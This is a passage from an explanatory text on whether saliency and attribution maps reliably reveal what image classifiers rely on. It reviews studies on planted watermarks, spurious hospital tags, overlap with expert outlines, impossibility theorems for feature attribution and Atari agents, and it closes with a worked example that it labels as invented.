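For a region of exactly that size, a figure of 69% would mean that the average pixel inside it is about 3.3 times as bright as the average pixel outside. That may be enough for someone who knows where to look. But SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of alteration, which a user looking for an unknown flaw can't know in advance.

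The objection from *AttributionLab* matters little here. A network might use only one corner of the watermark, but this measure only requires the attribution to lie inside the watermark, not to fill it.

The methods often found a watermark when it was present but missed its absence. A network can recognise the unmarked class by the missing watermark, and a correct map then highlights the empty place where the watermark would have been. This failure matters in medicine, where "no disease" is often the result that needs explaining.

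In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues left the birds partly informative. Suppose the birds alone allow an accuracy of 80%, the altered region alone allows 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, gives:

- Region: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35
- Birds: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

The region should therefore get 70% of the credit, or more if the network uses the birds less. SHAP followed this pattern clearly for watermarks, but no method did so for the other alterations, even though SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values.

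Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before analysing the real network. They should train another network that must use a known feature, then check that their method highlights it. This is good advice if the planted feature resembles the flaw they are worried about, because a method that highlights a watermark may still miss a slight blur.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In most of these experiments, the person reading the map knows what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies a harder case, in which an engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

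Researchers trained networks to rely on a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm this, they added the cue to images without it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class linked to the cue. They counted a network as relying on the cue if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and required a normal network to stay below 10%.

The table shows the structural similarity between each method's maps of tagged images and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The hand X-rays come from a task of estimating children's bone age.

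| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, network relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, network ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog photographs, network relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog photographs, network ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. For the dog photographs, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better in the network that didn't use it. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore a reason to test whether the network relies on it, but poor evidence that it does.

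A map can't highlight a tag if none of the inspected images has one. The maps of the two kinds of network differed on such images, but maps also differ between networks that differ only in their random seed, so a difference would not lead anyone to suspect the tag. Background blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). TCAV measures how strongly a network depends on a concept the user defines with example images. The table gives median ratings for networks that relied on a spurious cue.

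| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody in the uninformed groups clearly rejected the faulty networks, and that among informed people only those with TCAV did. That is a fair reading, but SmoothGrad lowered the median from 4 to 3, so its maps did make people less confident in a faulty network.

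*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious cues. It compares explanations from networks with and without a spurious cue, using a measure that works for every type of explanation. Even if the measured difference is clear, a person looking at a single network still has to notice what is wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend making maps for people who already suspect that a network relies on a visible cue. The maps should be for the class linked to the cue and use images that contain it. But Adebayo and colleagues checked whether a network relied on a cue without using maps, and anyone who suspects a particular cue can run the same check.

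### Why overlap with the object is weak evidence

Without a planted cue, researchers often compare a map with an expert's outline. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, did this for 11 networks, five attribution methods and three image collections. Their main measure is the share of the map's K brightest pixels that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels the outline encloses. A random map's score would be about the fraction of the image inside the outline.

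AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other. The ranges cover all 11 networks.

| | COVID-19 X-rays | Pets | Collapsed lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline's share of the image | 18.1% | 29.7% | 1.4% |
| AUC | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Overlap, gradient | 25–30% | 32–37% | 1–3% |
| Overlap, Grad-CAM | 20–35% | 31–46% | 1–2% |

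For pets, the gradient maps overlapped with the animals only slightly more than chance, although all but one of the networks had an AUC of at least 0.98. It seems unlikely that these networks recognised animals mainly from the background, so the overlap is probably low because gradient maps are noisy.

The results for X-rays of collapsed lungs are harder to interpret. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the outlined area. But the outlines are tiny, so a slightly misplaced map barely overlaps them, and doctors may also use signs elsewhere in the image. Low overlap can mean that the network uses the wrong part of the image, that the map is wrong, or that the outline is incomplete. A direct test would replace the outlined area with healthy-looking tissue and check whether the network still detects a collapsed lung.

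High overlap is ambiguous too, because even an edge detector can produce it, and so can the map of a network that relies on a dog's collar.

Their second measure accounts for sign by averaging the share of positive attribution inside the outline and the share of negative attribution outside it. If the outline covers 30% of the image, a random map scores (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5, and most gradient-based results were very close to this. But a map that puts all its attribution on the object, with both positive and negative values, also scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Integrated gradients can produce such a map, as it did for the eye lesions with positive rims and negative interiors. So a score of 0.5 does not show that the map is random.

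Larger networks' maps did not reliably overlap better with human outlines. In 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes, the largest network was significantly better in 11, smaller ones matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the differences were small. These results give little reason to expect better classifiers to produce maps closer to human outlines, but they don't show whether the maps of larger networks are less faithful.

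### What integrated gradients cannot guarantee

Even a correctly computed contribution may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods, users can't safely conclude from a positive value that raising the pixel would raise the score, or from a value of zero that the pixel doesn't matter.

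The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of functions that each take one pixel, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function.

The problem arises even in an image with one pixel. If the pixel is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the pixel's attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), because there are no other pixels.

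| | Score for x below 0.5 | Score for x from 0.5 upwards | Attribution at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | x | x | 1 | Score rises |
| Network B | 3x | 2 − x | 1 | Score falls |
| Network C | 1 − x | x | 0 | Score rises |

A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. A and C respond identically to any change that keeps x above 0.5, yet C's attribution is zero. The attribution depends on the distant baseline, but the user is asking what happens near the image.

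The general theorem makes two assumptions. First, the baseline gives the pixel a value outside the range of changes the user cares about. A black baseline does this unless the pixel is already nearly black. Second, the user can't rule out networks like B and C. For any chosen behaviour near the image, the possible networks must include ones with that behaviour but different linear pieces further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption, but linear classifiers do not, and these methods work for them.

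Under these assumptions, no rule that uses the pixel's attribution to tell two behaviours apart, such as "rises" and "falls", does better than a coin flip in the worst case. The rule's lowest rate of correct answers among networks with one behaviour and its lowest rate among networks with the other add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin flip.

This is a worst-case result, so training might still produce networks where the attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range and tested whether the maps predicted the direction of the effect, or which features had large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images they were also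 close to guessing.

The image results concern single pixels, which limits their practical importance, because few people want to know what happens if one pixel becomes 10% brighter. But the theorem also extends to groups of pixels, so choosing a larger region doesn't restore the guarantee.

For small enough changes, the user can rely on the plain gradient to answer their question. In the table, it is 1 for A and C and −1 for B.

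*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, which needs only very simple functions and one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features, and it proposes networks built around such groups.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then testing it directly on the network. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, a researcher can replace it with 20 different patches and run the network on each version. This takes 20 forward passes, which is less computation than integrated gradients usually needs. A map can help the researcher choose what to test, since an image contains far more regions than anyone could try.

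### The spoon and the jar

Fong and Vedaldi computed a deletion mask for a photograph that their network classified as "chocolate sauce". They expected the mask to cover the jar of sauce, but it marked a spoon. They then edited the photograph by hand and found that the spoon supported the label more than the jar did.

They suspected that the training photographs of chocolate sauce showed more spoons than jars, and the ones they looked at seemed to confirm this. The edit supports a claim about only one photograph. Showing that the network treats spoons in general as evidence of chocolate sauce would require adding spoons to other pictures. Some of those spoons should be clean, because the network might be responding to sauce on the spoon.

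### Moving the bricks

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers take this second step. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims based on maps of agents, programs that learn to play Atari games by trial and error. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experiments.

Some of the claims were unfalsifiable, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues propose a fixed form for claims drawn from a saliency map: a named object is bright on the map, so the agent has learned to recognise something specific, which leads to a specific behaviour.

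They wrote three claims in this form and tested each one in versions of the games where they could move objects or change the displayed score.

- **Tunnels in Breakout.** The player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a gap in the bricks was bright on the map. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer in some positions and brighter in others, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel was.
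- **The score in Amidar.** The displayed score was often as bright as the player's own character, as if the agent used it as a guide. The researchers reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent's results worsened by different amounts, but the map hardly changed. Correlations between the two changes were only 0.04 to 0.27.
- **Enemies in Amidar.** Nearby enemies seemed brighter than distant ones. After the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and brightness was between −0.06 and 0.04.

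Tests supported none of the three claims. The researchers had formed the impression about the enemy themselves, by watching the maps. Before they moved anything, they measured brightness over 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship.

However, two of the tests mainly measured whether the map changed as expected. An agent might aim at every tunnel even if the map highlights only some of them. To find out, a researcher would have to move the tunnel and record where the agent sends the ball. The experiments show that these maps are unreliable guides to the agents' behaviour, but they don't fully establish what the agents had learned. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

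They also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the researcher intended. Moving a player to another part of the board, for instance, also changes its distance from every enemy. Painting a spoon out of a photograph may likewise remove its shadow or leave a smudge. The usual remedy is a control edit that leaves a similar smudge elsewhere.

### A worked record

The following record uses invented numbers. A network classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In one photograph, a deletion mask marks a ruler that a doctor placed next to the lesion.

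| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the ruler raise the network's probability of "malignant"? |
| Score | Softmax probability of "malignant", 0.91 for this photograph |
| Baseline image | Blurred copy, standard deviation 10 pixels; probability 0.06 |
| Mask settings | 28 × 28 values, 300 steps, both penalty weights and the random seeds on file |
| Runs | 20 random starting masks; 14 ended on the ruler (losses 0.21–0.23) and 6 on the lesion's border (0.22–0.24) |
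| Check of the mask | Blurring the ruler lowers the probability by 0.52; blurring 50 equally large regions elsewhere lowers it by 0.04 on average and 0.11 at most |
| Randomised networks | 20, none of whose masks marks the ruler |
| Intervention | Add a ruler to 200 new photographs that have none |
| Control edit | Add a plain strip of the same size and average colour in the same place |
| Result | Average probability 0.45 with the ruler and 0.33 with the strip |
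| Other regions tested | Lesion border, a hair and a pen mark, with all results on file |

The masks ended in two places, the ruler and the lesion's border, with nearly equal losses. For this photograph, hiding either one is enough to make the score collapse, so it would be wrong to report only the ruler or to average the two groups of masks.

The evidence for a wider claim comes from the 200 new photographs. The average difference in score between the ruler and the strip is 0.12. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.20/√200, or about 0.014, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.15. The strip serves as a control because any object at the edge of the picture might raise the score slightly.

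The researcher can claim that, in photographs like these, adding this ruler raises this network's probability of "malignant" by about 0.12 more than adding a plain strip does. If the 200 photographs came from one hospital, the claim covers only that hospital's photographs. The researcher would need to repeat the test with other rulers to extend the claim to them, and would need photographs with known diagnoses to show that real rulers cause wrong diagnoses.

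The mask gave the researcher a reason to test the ruler, but it is not part of the evidence for this claim. The result would be equally strong if a colleague had suggested the test. The researcher still has to list the other regions tested, because someone who tests 20 regions with no effect should expect about one of the 95% intervals to exclude zero by chance.
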